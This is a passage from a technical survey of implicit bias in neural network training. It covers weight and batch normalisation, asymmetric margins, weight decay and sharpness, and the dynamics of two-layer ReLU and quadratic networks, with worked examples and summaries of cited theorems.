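In the standard version, the lengths of the units' weight vectors end up proportional to their gradients, as they do at the KKT points that ordinary training approaches. The exponential version gives units with longer weight vectors a growing advantage. It follows the same equation as the three-layer diagonal network under logistic loss.

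Suppose two units have equal pulls and lengths 1 and 0.9. Under the exponential version, $1/\|w_u\|$ falls at the same rate for both, so the two reciprocals always differ by about $0.11$. As the first length tends to infinity, the second approaches 9, so its share of the total weight tends to zero. Morwani and Ramaswamy prove a general form of this instability, which makes solutions with few active units likely but does not guarantee the smallest possible number.

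The effect appeared in a two-layer ReLU network with 20 hidden units, trained on the XOR problem, in which opposite corners of a square share a label. With the output weights fixed at 1 or $-1$, perfect accuracy requires at least four hidden units. The network with exponential normalisation ended with exactly four growing units, while the unnormalised network used all 20. The target loss was near $e^{-50}$, or about $10^{-22}$, far below what ordinary training reaches.

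Morwani and Ramaswamy tested whether this sparsity is useful by pruning two-layer ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. They removed the hidden units whose weights had grown least. For the same share of units removed, networks with exponential weight normalisation kept much higher test accuracy than unnormalised networks or those with standard weight normalisation, but only when trained to a sufficiently low loss.

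Morwani and Ramaswamy prove that, under the assumptions below, both versions select the largest-margin classifier in fully connected linear networks for almost all separable datasets. A preference for few active units can therefore leave the predictor unchanged.

These theorems cover both gradient flow and gradient descent, but they assume more than the KKT theorem for ordinary homogeneous networks does. The network's output must be twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes the ReLU networks in the experiments. The loss must tend to zero, the direction of the weights and the relative losses of the examples must converge, and the margin must be positive in the limit. For gradient descent, the theorems also require the product of step size, weight length and gradient to tend to zero for every unit. Morwani and Ramaswamy show that a constant step size satisfies this requirement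 under the other assumptions.

The KKT theorem does not apply directly to standard weight normalisation, although the network is still homogeneous in $g$ and $v$ together. Under gradient flow, at least one $g$ grows to infinity while every $\|v\|$ stays fixed, so the $v$ components of the limiting parameter direction are zero. The proof fails because $v/\|v\|$ is not continuous there. The earlier results on margin growth and convergence speed still hold because they depend only on the path, along which $v$ never reaches zero.

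## What does batch normalisation select?

Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over a batch of training examples. If a unit produces the signals $z_1, \dots, z_n$ on a batch, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, batch normalisation replaces $z_i$ with

$$\gamma\,\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta .$$

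Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with the other weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor in batch normalisation depends on every example in the batch, so changing one example changes the outputs on all the others. Weight normalisation instead divides by the length of a weight vector, which does not depend on the data. In a linear classifier, batch normalisation's dependence on the whole batch is enough to make training select a solution other than the maximum margin one.

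### Why the margins become equal

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, treat the whole training set as one batch. They centre the inputs so that their mean is zero, leave out $\beta$ and $\epsilon$, and train $w$ and $\gamma$ by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The model is

$$f(a) = \gamma\,\frac{a\cdot w}{\sigma(w)}, \qquad \sigma(w)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (a_i\cdot w)^2 .$$

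Let $q_i = y_i\,a_i\cdot w/\sigma(w)$, so that example $i$ has signed output $\gamma q_i$. Whatever $w$ is, the average of $q_i^2$ is 1. The average of $q_i$ is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every $q_i$ is 1. Since the logistic loss $\ell$ is convex and decreasing,

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(\gamma q_i) \;\ge\; \ell\Big(\gamma\,\frac1n\sum_i q_i\Big) \;\ge\; \ell(\gamma)$$

for every $\gamma > 0$. Raising one example's output above the others uses up part of a fixed total, so the loss is lowest when all are equal. Cao and colleagues call this solution the uniform margin: every training example lies equally far from the boundary.

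To show that training gets there, they take a vector $w^*$ with $y_i\,a_i\cdot w^* = 1$ for all $i$ and calculate how far the negative gradient points towards it:

$$-\nabla_w L\cdot w^* = \frac{\gamma}{2n^2\sigma(w)}\sum_{i,j}(q_j - q_i)(p_i q_j - p_j q_i), \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma q_i}} .$$

If example $j$ has a larger positive margin than example $i$, its pull $p_j$ is smaller, so both brackets are positive. Every pair with unequal margins therefore moves $w$ towards $w^*$. The loss does not depend on the length of $w$, and small steps hardly change that length, so $w$ must change direction.

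The main assumption is that $w^*$ exists, meaning that $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns have a solution. Cao and colleagues note that for generic inputs they almost always do when $d \ge n$, and sometimes do when $d$ is smaller. Because of centring, adding up the equations $a_i\cdot w^* = y_i$ gives zero on the left, so the two classes must have the same number of examples. The theorem also requires a small step size, an initial $\gamma$ of 1, and a small initial value for the part of $w$ in the span of the inputs.

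### Three points

Our example dataset has three points with label 1 and inputs $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$, plus a mirror image of each with the opposite input and label. The mirror images centre the data and balance the classes. They have the same signed outputs as the originals, so we only need to follow the original three.

| Direction of $w$ | Distances from the boundary | Values of $q_i$ |
|---|---|---|
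| $(1,1)$, maximum margin | 1.41, 2.12, 2.83 | 0.64, 0.96, 1.29 |
| $(0,1)$, uniform margin | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under gradient descent, $w$ tends to $(1,1)$ without batch normalisation and to $(0,1)$ with it. The solution $(0,1)$ gives no weight to the first input, although that input alone would classify every example correctly. Least squares with the labels as targets would also select $(0,1)$.

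Convergence is also much faster than for an unnormalised classifier, which approaches its limiting direction at a rate of order $1/\log t$. Cao and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the $q_i$ is at most $\exp(-\Omega(\log^2 t))$, where $\Omega(\log^2 t)$ means at least a positive constant times $\log^2 t$. In their bound, this difference shrinks at a relative rate proportional to $\gamma e^{-\gamma}$. Since $\gamma$ grows like $\log t$, the rate is about $(\log t)/t$, and summing it over the steps up to $t$ gives the $\log^2 t$ in the exponent.

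The three points converge faster still. With exponential loss, $\|w\| = 1$ and $w$ already close to $(0,1)$, gradient flow takes about 47 units of time to raise $\gamma$ from 2 to 4. In that time, the first weight shrinks relative to the second by a factor of more than ten million.

### Equal margins for every patch

Cao and colleagues extend the theorem to a two-layer linear convolutional network with one filter $w$. The network sums the normalised outputs over $P$ patches of the input and computes $\sigma(w)$ over all patches of all examples. By the same argument, the bias is now towards equal outputs on every patch, a patch-wise uniform margin. Such a margin exists only if $nP$ equations have a common solution. Least squares on the summed outputs would determine only the sum for each example.

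The paper gives two kinds of data on which this classifier predicts better than the maximum-margin classifier. In one, every patch contains the same signal, multiplied by the label, plus much stronger noise perpendicular to it. With $d = 2n$ and at least four patches, there are more patch conditions than dimensions, so the only filter that satisfies them all points along the signal and makes no test errors. The maximum-margin classifier has to satisfy only $n$ conditions and can use the noise to do so, and its test error rate stays above a positive constant.

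In the other, most examples carry a strong signal in one of two patches, but a fraction $n^{-3/4}$ carry a weak signal instead, and the strong feature is added to their other patch with a random sign. Equal patch margins force the filter to give the weak signal a large weight. Its error rate is then at most $n^{-10}$, while the maximum-margin classifier's is at least $n^{-3/4}/4$.

Cao and colleagues designed both cases to favour equal margins, and note that other data would favour the maximum margin. Changing the second input in the three-point example from 1 to 0.1 gives such a case. The uniform classifier still relies on that input alone. If that input has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 on new examples, the uniform classifier misclassifies 16% of them, while the maximum-margin classifier makes almost no errors. The maximum-margin classifier therefore does better when a strong, reliable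 feature varies in size and a weak one is constant in the training set but noisy elsewhere.

Equal margins could also be harmful when some examples are mislabelled. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, trained five image architectures on four datasets with some labels flipped. The versions with batch normalisation fitted the flipped labels more accurately throughout. This result is consistent with the tendency towards equal margins but does not test it, since the networks are deep and nonlinear. Doan and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which the ratio $\gamma/\sigma$ amplifies an outlier's gradient.

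### A margin that counts only some of the weights

The uniform margin is also a maximum margin if we measure the size of the weights by $\gamma$ alone. The smallest $\gamma$ that satisfies $\gamma q_i \ge 1$ for all $i$ is lowest when the smallest $q_i$ is as large as possible, which happens when all the $q_i$ are equal.

*The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) proves a general theorem of this kind for quasi-homogeneous networks. A network is quasi-homogeneous if each weight $\theta_i$ has a rate $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that multiplying every $\theta_i$ by $c^{\lambda_i}$ multiplies the output by $c$. In a homogeneous network of order $L$, every rate can be $1/L$. In a two-layer ReLU network with biases, the output bias has rate 1 and all other weights have rate $1/2$. If a network normalises its last hidden layer, the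 output weights have rate 1 and earlier weights have rate 0.

Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the suitably rescaled weights tend to a KKT point of

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i:\,\lambda_i = \lambda_{\max}} \theta_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta; a_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i .$$

Only the weights with the highest rate enter the sum, because they grow fastest and eventually dominate the direction of training. The theorem assumes that the loss has fallen far enough for every example to be classified correctly, that the rescaled weights converge, and that no classifier can separate the data without the highest-rate weights.

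This asymmetry can put the boundary very close to the data. Kunin and colleagues consider two balls of radius $r$ centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1 from it. In their linear classifier, some coefficients are single weights and the others are products of several weights, so only the single weights have the highest rate. If the centres' component along the product coordinates has length 0.5 and $r = 0.51$, the ordinary maximum-margin boundary is 0.49 away from the balls, but by their formula the asymmetric one is only 0.15 away. That distance shrinks to zero as $r$ falls to 0.5, where the single weights are no longer needed to separate the balls.

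Kunin and colleagues apply the same theorem to networks with layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden vector using that vector's own mean and spread, so no example affects another. They assume that the earlier layers can produce any normalised features and that there are at least as many features as classes. At every global optimum of the margin problem, all training examples of a class then have the same final features, and the class vectors form a regular simplex, in which all pairs are equally far apart. This pattern is called neural collapse. All training examples again have equal margins. But the theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which may not show collapse.

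RMSNorm, a common alternative in language models, omits the mean subtraction, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) proves that mean subtraction lowers a Bayesian measure of effective complexity by $m/2$, where $m$ is the number of rows in the next weight matrix, whereas RMSNorm leaves the measure unchanged. The reduction occurs because mean subtraction confines the features to a hyperplane, so adding the same number to every entry in a row of that matrix does not change the layer's output. The result describes the available solutions rather than which one training finds.

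### What weight decay adds

In Cao and colleagues' linear model, equal margins on the training set do not fully determine the classifier. The gradient lies in the span of the inputs and is perpendicular to $w$, so gradient flow preserves both the part of $w$ outside the span and the length of the part inside it. A random initialisation therefore leaves a random part outside the span, and a smaller initialisation does not reduce that part's share of $w$.

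Weight decay multiplies all weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step. It can remove this random part, but only if steps are finite. In the limit of small steps, it shrinks the parts inside and outside the span at the same rate, so it does not change the weights' direction. Finite gradient steps lengthen the part inside the span, so the part outside shrinks relative to it as long as the gradient does not vanish.

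Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, show why the gradient persists. They study full-batch gradient descent with weight decay on networks whose loss does not depend on the overall size of the weights $w$. They measure flatness with the spherical sharpness $s$, the largest curvature of the loss after rescaling the weights to unit length. As with weight normalisation, the effective step size for the direction of $w$ is about $\eta/\|w\|^2$.

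Once the loss is nearly zero, the gradient is tiny and weight decay shortens $w$, which raises the effective step size. When the effective step size passes the stability limit of $2/s$, the weights start to jump from one side of the valley of solutions to the other. These jumps produce larger gradients, which lengthen $w$ and bring the effective step size back down. The jumps then fade, and the cycle repeats.

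During the jumps, the weights drift along the valley. At distance $h$ from the valley floor, the loss is about $\tfrac12 s h^2$. Since $s$ varies along the valley, the gradient has a small component in that direction, and descent moves the weights to where $s$ is smaller. Averaged over a cycle, the direction of the weights follows a flow that lowers $\log s$, and each step advances the flow by time $\eta\lambda$. The theorem requires a small $\eta\lambda$, a smooth loss, a smooth set of minimisers with a single sharpest direction, and a start close to this set.

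Lyu and colleagues study linear regression with a batch-normalised output, fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to match the spread and mean of the targets. The sharpness of a fit is then proportional to the squared Euclidean norm of its effective coefficients. The sharpness-reducing flow therefore ends at the fit with the smallest norm wherever it starts, while plain gradient flow can end at any fit.

Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that the drift can help prediction. In one, they trained a full-size product $UV^\top$, with batch normalisation on its output, to complete a $50\times50$ matrix of rank 2 from 800 entries. After about 2,000 steps the sharpness dropped, the matrix approached low rank and the test loss fell from 1.12 to 0.013. They leave open why lower sharpness should favour low rank.

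They also trained an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It reached 100% training accuracy after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 steps its sharpness kept falling, and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, after which test accuracy reached 84.3%. Test accuracy stayed at 66.4% without weight decay and was 56.8% without normalisation. Weight decay and normalisation both clearly mattered, but most of the gain came after the instability, and the small-step theorem does not describe that instability.

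In many networks, normalisation removes the effect of weight scale in only some layers. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), which links normalisation and weight decay to sudden spikes in the loss, reports that at the same learning rate, weight decay shrank two of these layers much more than the output layer, whose scale still matters.

### Mini-batches can change the answer

The uniform-margin and sharpness theorems concern full-batch gradient descent, and the asymmetric-margin theorem concerns gradient flow on the full training loss. Practitioners usually train on mini-batches, each with its own mean and variance.

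Wu, Yun and Sra (2023), in *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization*, analyse linear models that normalise their inputs. If the batches stay the same throughout training, SGD minimises a distorted loss in which each example is normalised with its own batch. For regression, they prove that SGD converges to the minimum of this loss. Reshuffling before every pass averages the distortion over all possible batches, which usually brings the solution closer to the full-batch solution.

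In classification, fixed batches can make the normalised data separable even when the full-batch data are not. The weights then grow without bound in a direction that misclassifies some examples under full-batch normalisation, and the full-batch loss diverges. This happened with deeper linear networks on CIFAR-10 when the batches were fixed, but not when they were reshuffled.

Training with SGD and weight decay need not settle at a single solution. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the weights approach a stationary distribution that depends on the product $\eta\lambda$. Lyu and colleagues expect that the relevant measure of sharpness under SGD may also depend on the structure of the gradient noise.

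## Which function does a two-layer ReLU network choose in regression?

A two-layer ReLU network sends an input $a$ through $m$ hidden units, called neurons, and adds up their outputs:

$$f(a) = \sum_{k=1}^m v_k \max(0,\, w_k\cdot a).$$

Because of the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, neuron $k$ is active on the half of the input space where $w_k\cdot a > 0$ and outputs zero on the other half. Appending a constant 1 to every input gives each neuron a bias term, which shifts the boundary between the two halves.

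An example contributes to a neuron's gradient only while the neuron is active on it. Because the set of active examples can change during training, the exact results for linear models do not apply.

### One neuron has no exact regulariser

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, start with a single neuron, $f(a) = \max(0, w\cdot a)$, trained by gradient flow from $w = 0$. (They set the ReLU's slope at zero to a positive number, since otherwise training would never start.) Their data set has three examples and a parameter $\gamma \ge 0$:

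| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| $(3, -1, 0)$ | 16 |
| $(4, 2, 0)$ | 18 |
| $(0, \gamma, \gamma)$ | 0 |

The first two examples force $w = (5, -1, s)$. If $\gamma > 0$, the third requires only $w\cdot a \le 0$, which holds for every $s \le 1$. The fit with the smallest norm has $s = 0$.

At the start, the first two examples push the second weight up, so the neuron becomes active on the third example and outputs a positive number where the target is 0. The third example then pushes the second and third weights down. Later the second weight falls towards $-1$, the neuron becomes inactive on the third example, and the third weight stops changing, at about $-0.04$ for $\gamma = 1$ and $-0.21$ for $\gamma = 5$.

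The KKT conditions for the smallest norm allow the third example to contribute to $w$ only if $w\cdot a$ is exactly zero on it at the end. In this case the example contributed early and then became inactive, but its contribution remained in $w$.

Suppose the selected fit always minimised some function $R(w)$. With $\gamma = 0$ training selects $(5,-1,0)$, and with $\gamma = 5$ it selects $(5,-1,-0.21)$. Both vectors fit both data sets, so $R$ must have the same value at both. Rotating the inputs rotates the training path, and scaling the targets scales it, so $R$ cannot change when we add to any nonzero vector a perpendicular step of about 4% of its length. Vardi and Shamir combine this with the fact that the selected fit has the lowest value of $R$ among all fits, and derive that in three or more dimensions $R$ is constant except possibly at zero.

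The theorem rules out an exact regulariser, but in this example the selected norm exceeds the smallest one by less than 0.1%, even for $\gamma = 5$.

Vardi and Shamir also bound the miss for any data. Let $w^*$ be a fit. Because the ReLU never decreases,

$$\big(\max(0, w\cdot a_i) - \max(0, w^*\cdot a_i)\big)\,(w\cdot a_i - w^*\cdot a_i) \ge 0$$

for every example, and it follows that gradient flow never increases the distance from $w$ to $w^*$. If training from zero converges to a fit, that fit is therefore at most $\|w^*\|$ away from $w^*$, and its norm is at most $2\|w^*\|$. Taking $w^*$ to be the smallest fit gives the bound: the selected norm is at most twice the minimum. For a strictly increasing activation, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative numbers, no example ever becomes inactive and training selects exactly the fit nearest to the start.

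If the neuron also has a trained output weight $v$, gradient flow conserves $v^2 - \|w\|^2$, so a tiny initialisation leads to $|v| \approx \|w\|$. Vardi and Shamir argue that this balance is the only property a regulariser could express. Their argument relies on an assumption about where training ends on the same data set, which they support with simulations but do not prove.

### Small weights turn before they grow

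With restrictions on the data, exact answers become possible again. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, assume that all inputs are orthogonal to each other. They start each neuron with $|v_k| = \|w_k\|$ at a small scale $\alpha$. The conservation law keeps these two sizes equal, and the sign $s_k$ of $v_k$ never changes. Let $b_i$ be the targets, $\hat w_k$ the direction of $w_k$, and

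$$D_k = \frac1n \sum_{i\,:\,w_k\cdot a_i > 0} (b_i - f(a_i))\,a_i .$$

Gradient flow then splits into one equation for length and one for direction:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\|w_k\| = s_k\,\hat w_k\cdot D_k, \qquad \frac{d\hat w_k}{dt} = s_k\big(D_k - (\hat w_k\cdot D_k)\,\hat w_k\big).$$

Neither right-hand side depends on the neuron's length. A neuron therefore takes about the same time to turn however small $\alpha$ is, but its time to grow from size $\alpha$ to size 1 is proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the neurons finish turning while the network's output is still nearly zero. Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018.

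When inputs are orthogonal, each example affects only the component of $w_k$ along its own input. If a neuron has a positive output weight, its components along the positive-target examples on which it is active grow, while those along negative-target examples shrink until the neuron is inactive on them. Its weight vector $w_k$ ends up pointing along the sum of $b_i a_i$ over the positive-target examples on which the neuron was active at the start. Neurons with negative output weights behave the same way with the target signs reversed.

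Growth comes next. Let $D_+$ be $\frac1n\sum b_i a_i$ over all positive-target examples, and $u$ the sum of $\|w_k\|^2$ over the neurons aligned with it. Then

$$\dot u \approx 2\|D_+\|\,u\left(1 - \frac{u}{n\|D_+\|}\right),$$

the same kind of equation that governs an eigenvalue in matrix factorisation. These neurons stay tiny until about time $\log(1/\alpha)/\|D_+\|$ and then quickly fit all the positive targets. The neurons for negative targets follow at $\log(1/\alpha)/\|D_-\|$, with $D_-$ defined in the same way. (The order is reversed if $D_-$ is longer.) In between, the loss stays on a plateau.

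Boursier and colleagues prove that the flow converges to zero error for small enough $\alpha$, and that as $\alpha \to 0$ the endpoint has the smallest sum of squared weights of any zero-error fit. This endpoint is equivalent to a network with two neurons, one for each sign.

For two perpendicular unit inputs with targets 3 and 4, one neuron with $v\,w = (3,4)$ in the basis of the inputs fits both, and its squared weights sum to $2 \times 5 = 10$. Using a separate neuron for each example gives a larger sum, $6 + 8 = 14$. However, training can reach the single-neuron solution only if some neuron with a positive output weight is active on both examples at the start.

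### What happens in narrower networks

In general, the theorem requires one neuron that starts active on all the positive-target examples and has a positive output weight, and another that starts active on all the negative-target examples and has a negative output weight. With 20 positive targets, a randomly initialised neuron has about a one in two million chance of being the first kind, so the width needed grows exponentially with the number of examples.

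Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) analyse networks of realistic width in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*. A width of order $\log n$ is enough to fit the data, but with fewer than roughly $2^n$ neurons, training fails with high probability to find the solution with the smallest norm. They show that, as $\alpha \to 0$, the network learns one neuron at a time, and a short algorithm can compute the order without training the network.

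All neurons have the same distance to cover, $\log(1/\alpha)$, and neuron $k$ moves at speed $\|D_k\|$. This speed depends on how many unfitted examples of the right sign the neuron is active on and how large their targets are. When the first neuron arrives, it grows, fits all of those examples and stops. The others then turn towards the examples that remain unfitted and continue from where they were at new speeds. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 orthogonal inputs, the loss dropped at the times the algorithm predicted.

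Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples of its sign. Suppose there are 10,000 positive targets, all equal to 1. A single neuron could fit them with squared weights that sum to 200. Repeated halving gives

$$200\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\sqrt2} + \dots\right) \approx 480,$$

while one neuron per example would need 20,000. The bound that Town and colleagues prove is looser, at five times the minimum when all targets have the same size, but it likewise grows only like $\sqrt n$. It requires the logarithm of the width to grow more slowly than about $n^{1/8}$, so it does not reach the exponential widths at which the exact result takes over.

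### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Real inputs are seldom exactly orthogonal, and there can be no more orthogonal inputs than dimensions. However, random inputs in a very high dimension are nearly orthogonal. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study this case under gradient descent with finite steps, for a single neuron with output weight $1$ and for a pair of neurons with output weights fixed at $1$ and $-1$.

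A single neuron of this kind cannot produce a negative output, so the best it can do on negative targets is to output zero. Let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the eigenvalues of the input covariance, which is the average squared length of an input. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- the dimension is at least a large constant times $n^2$, if all eigenvalues are equal;
- the sizes of the targets lie between two positive bounds;
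- the starting weights are small, and the neuron is active on every example;
- the step size is of order $1/\Lambda$.

With high probability, a single step then leaves the neuron active on all the positive-target examples and inactive on all the others, and this pattern never changes. Training is then ordinary least squares on the positive-target examples. It ends at a distance of order $\sqrt{n_-/\Lambda}$ from the best solution with the smallest norm, where $n_-$ is the number of negative targets. For the pair of neurons, which can fit both signs, the overall distance is of order $\sqrt{n/\Lambda}$.

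This gap is small when $\Lambda$ is large, but the solution's weights are then small too. For targets of size 1, the smallest-norm weights have a length of about $\sqrt{n_+/\Lambda}$, where $n_+$ is the number of positive targets. If positive and negative targets are equally common, the gap is therefore a fixed share of that length, however high the dimension.

The solution that training selects depends partly on the size of the first step. Suppose a ReLU is trained on two perpendicular unit inputs with targets $1$ and $-1$, starting from tiny positive weights with a step size of 0.5. The first step moves the weights to about $(0.5, -0.5)$. The ReLU is then inactive on the second example, so training ends at $(1, -0.5)$, whereas the smallest-norm solution is $(1, 0)$. Under gradient flow, the second weight would have stopped changing when it reached zero.

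The assumption about initialisation also matters. In simulations by Lai and colleagues, a positive-target example that was inactive at the start stayed inactive, and training ended at a poor local minimum. Their results for more than two neurons apply only when the neurons start in groups that are active on separate examples.

### Functions of one input

When the input $x$ is a single number, we can describe the selected function rather than the network's weights. A neuron $v\max(0, wx + c)$ has one kink, at $x = -c/w$, where its slope changes by $|vw|$ in magnitude. The network adds up these neurons, so its function is continuous and piecewise linear.

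In the kernel regime the kinks hardly move. Suppose that training changes only the output weights of a very wide network, that all $|w_k|$ are equal, and that the kinks have density $p(x)$. The fit with the smallest change in the weights then adds to the initial function a function $h$ that minimises

$$\int \frac{h''(x)^2}{p(x)}\,dx .$$

Squaring penalises one large bend more than many small ones, so the fit is smooth. If the kinks are evenly spread over a wide range, $h$ is close to a natural cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through given points. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) analyse wide networks in this regime.

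The representation cost leads to a different penalty. For each neuron, $v^2 + w^2 \ge 2|vw|$, so if biases are not penalised, the sum of squared weights is at least twice the total change of slope. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) gives an exact formula for networks of unlimited width. Its central term is the total change of slope, $\int |f''(x)|\,dx$. The formula needs another term because a straight line has no change of slope but still takes neurons to represent. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the formula to several inputs.

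The points $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ separate the two penalties.

| Fit | Value at $x = 0.5$ | Total change of slope | $\int f''(x)^2\,dx$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.50 | 2 | infinite |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.31 | 3 | 6 |

Minimising the total change of slope does not always determine a unique fit. For inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with targets 0, 0, 1 and 3, joining the points with straight lines gives slopes 0, 1 and 2, a total change of 2. A function that stays flat until $x = 1.5$ and then rises with slope 2 also fits the data and has the same total change.

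Counting the biases in the cost changes the picture again, and so does restricting $x$ to an interval. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that on a bounded interval the slopes and intercepts of the straight pieces matter as well as the kinks. Boursier and colleagues give an example with biases in which their theorem applies. The inputs are $-0.5$ and $2$, which become orthogonal once a constant 1 is appended, and the targets are $-1$ and $1$. The selected function is

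$$f(x) = 0.2\max(0,\,2x+1) - 0.8\max(0,\,1-0.5x).$$

Between the two points, the network's function matches the straight line through them, which has slope 0.8. Outside them, its slope is 0.4. The network's squared weights, including biases, sum to 2.68, compared with 4 for a network that computes the straight line everywhere.

No theorem shows that training without a penalty minimises the representation cost for one-dimensional data in general. The result for orthogonal inputs covers at most two points, because the appended constant makes the inputs two-dimensional. With three points, the claim can fail because training may not fit the data.

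### When training stops short of a fit

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove early alignment for general data under a condition on the landscape that neurons follow as they turn. By a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$, nearly all neurons that are still active point in one of a limited number of directions. How small $\alpha$ must be depends on the data but not on the width.

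Alignment produces simple functions, but it also removes neurons that the network may need later. A case covered by their second theorem is the set of points $(-0.9, 1)$, $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, 1)$, which form a V. Two neurons can fit it exactly. After appending the constant, every pair of inputs has a positive inner product, so a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on one point turns until it is active on all three. All these neurons align with

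$$\tfrac13\sum_i b_i\,(x_i, 1) = (0,\, 0.7),$$

which represents a constant function. On the training points they now act as one linear unit, and training converges to the least-squares line, here the constant 0.7. The errors, target minus prediction, are $0.3$, $-0.6$ and $0.3$.

To see why training cannot continue, let $h(x)$ be the output of any single neuron before its output weight. The gradient that would make this neuron grow is proportional to

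$$0.3\,h(-0.9) - 0.6\,h(0) + 0.3\,h(0.9).$$

Since $h$ is convex, its value in the middle is at most the average of its values at the two ends, so the sum is never negative. A neuron with a negative output weight therefore cannot lower the loss by growing. A neuron with a positive output weight could, if it had a kink between the points. But every neuron with a positive output weight is now either linear across the three points or inactive on all of them, so the sum is zero.

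This outcome holds for any number of neurons, including in the infinite-width limit. Earlier theorems guarantee that infinitely wide networks reach the global minimum, but only for a smooth activation or infinite data.

Having many examples can also prevent the network from fitting them. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) considers targets $b_i = \beta^*\cdot a_i + \text{noise}$ and inputs whose distribution is symmetric about zero. At the start of training, $D_k$ is the average of $b_i a_i$ over all examples, with those in one half of the input space counted as zero. By symmetry, this average tends to the same vector for every half-space as the number of examples grows, so the neurons can align with only two directions, one for each sign of the output weight.

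The theorem states that with at least about $d^3\log d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and a small enough start, a network of any width converges with high probability to

$$f(a) = \max(0,\,\beta_+\cdot a) - \max(0,\,-\beta_-\cdot a).$$

Here $\beta_+$ is the least-squares solution on the examples with positive $\beta^*\cdot a_i$, and $\beta_-$ is the solution on those with negative $\beta^*\cdot a_i$. They are nearly equal, so the function is nearly linear and does not fit the noise. The proof assumes that no input lies close to the boundary $\beta^*\cdot a = 0$, that the input covariance is close to the identity, and that the output weights start at least twice as large as the hidden ones.

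In experiments without these assumptions, networks with 10,000 neurons and five inputs fitted the training data exactly up to about 3,000 examples. With more examples, they no longer fitted the data exactly, despite having 60,000 weights, and their test loss came close to the noise level. At 500 examples, 69% of the neurons pointed away from both the least-squares direction and its opposite (absolute cosine similarity below 0.9). At 5,000 examples, 91% were aligned with one of the two. A few unaligned neurons kept the training loss slightly below that of least squares. Reducing the step size did not restore the exact fit, so large steps did not cause the failure to fit in these experiments.

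For such data, the question of which interpolating solution training selects has no answer, because training selects a function that does not interpolate.

### Quadratic activation is matrix factorisation

If each neuron squares its input instead of applying the ReLU, and all output weights are 1, the network computes

$$f(a) = \sum_k (w_k\cdot a)^2 = a^\top W^\top W a = \langle a a^\top,\; W^\top W\rangle,$$

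where the rows of $W$ are the vectors $w_k$. Training it is matrix sensing with $X = W^\top W$ and the measurement matrices $a_i a_i^\top$. The nuclear norm of $X$ is the sum of the squared weights. Orthogonal inputs give commuting measurement matrices, so the 2017 theorem on matrix factorisation applies to them. Inputs that are neither parallel nor orthogonal do not.

In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) train such a network on the outputs of a "teacher", a fixed network of the same kind with $p^*$ orthogonal neurons. The trained network, or "student", has $p \ge p^*$ neurons, and both networks average over their neurons instead of summing. One-pass SGD uses each example only once, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. With small steps, it follows gradient flow on the expected loss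 over all inputs.

The student's neurons first adjust their lengths. Their overlaps with the teacher's neurons then grow exponentially from nearly zero, while the loss stays on a plateau. Extra neurons help little because, if the step size grows in proportion to $p$, the rate of escape from the plateau depends only on $p^*$, and $p$ changes only a prefactor.

Zero error requires $W^\top W/p$ to equal the corresponding matrix of the teacher. This determines the function completely but leaves the weights free to rotate, so the solutions form a continuous family with

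$$p\,p^* - \tfrac12 p^*(p^*+1)$$

dimensions, or 12 for six student neurons and three teacher neurons. Bocchi and colleagues show that training converges to the member of this family closest to the starting weights. The reason is a conserved quantity. If $\rho$ is the matrix of inner products between student and teacher neurons, training changes $\rho$ but leaves $\rho(\rho^\top\rho)^{-1/2}$, its rotational part, unchanged. Their derivation starts the student's neurons at equal length and perpendicular to each other.

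Unlike in diagonal networks, the nearest weights give the right answer here, but the choice does not affect predictions because every member of the family computes the teacher's function.

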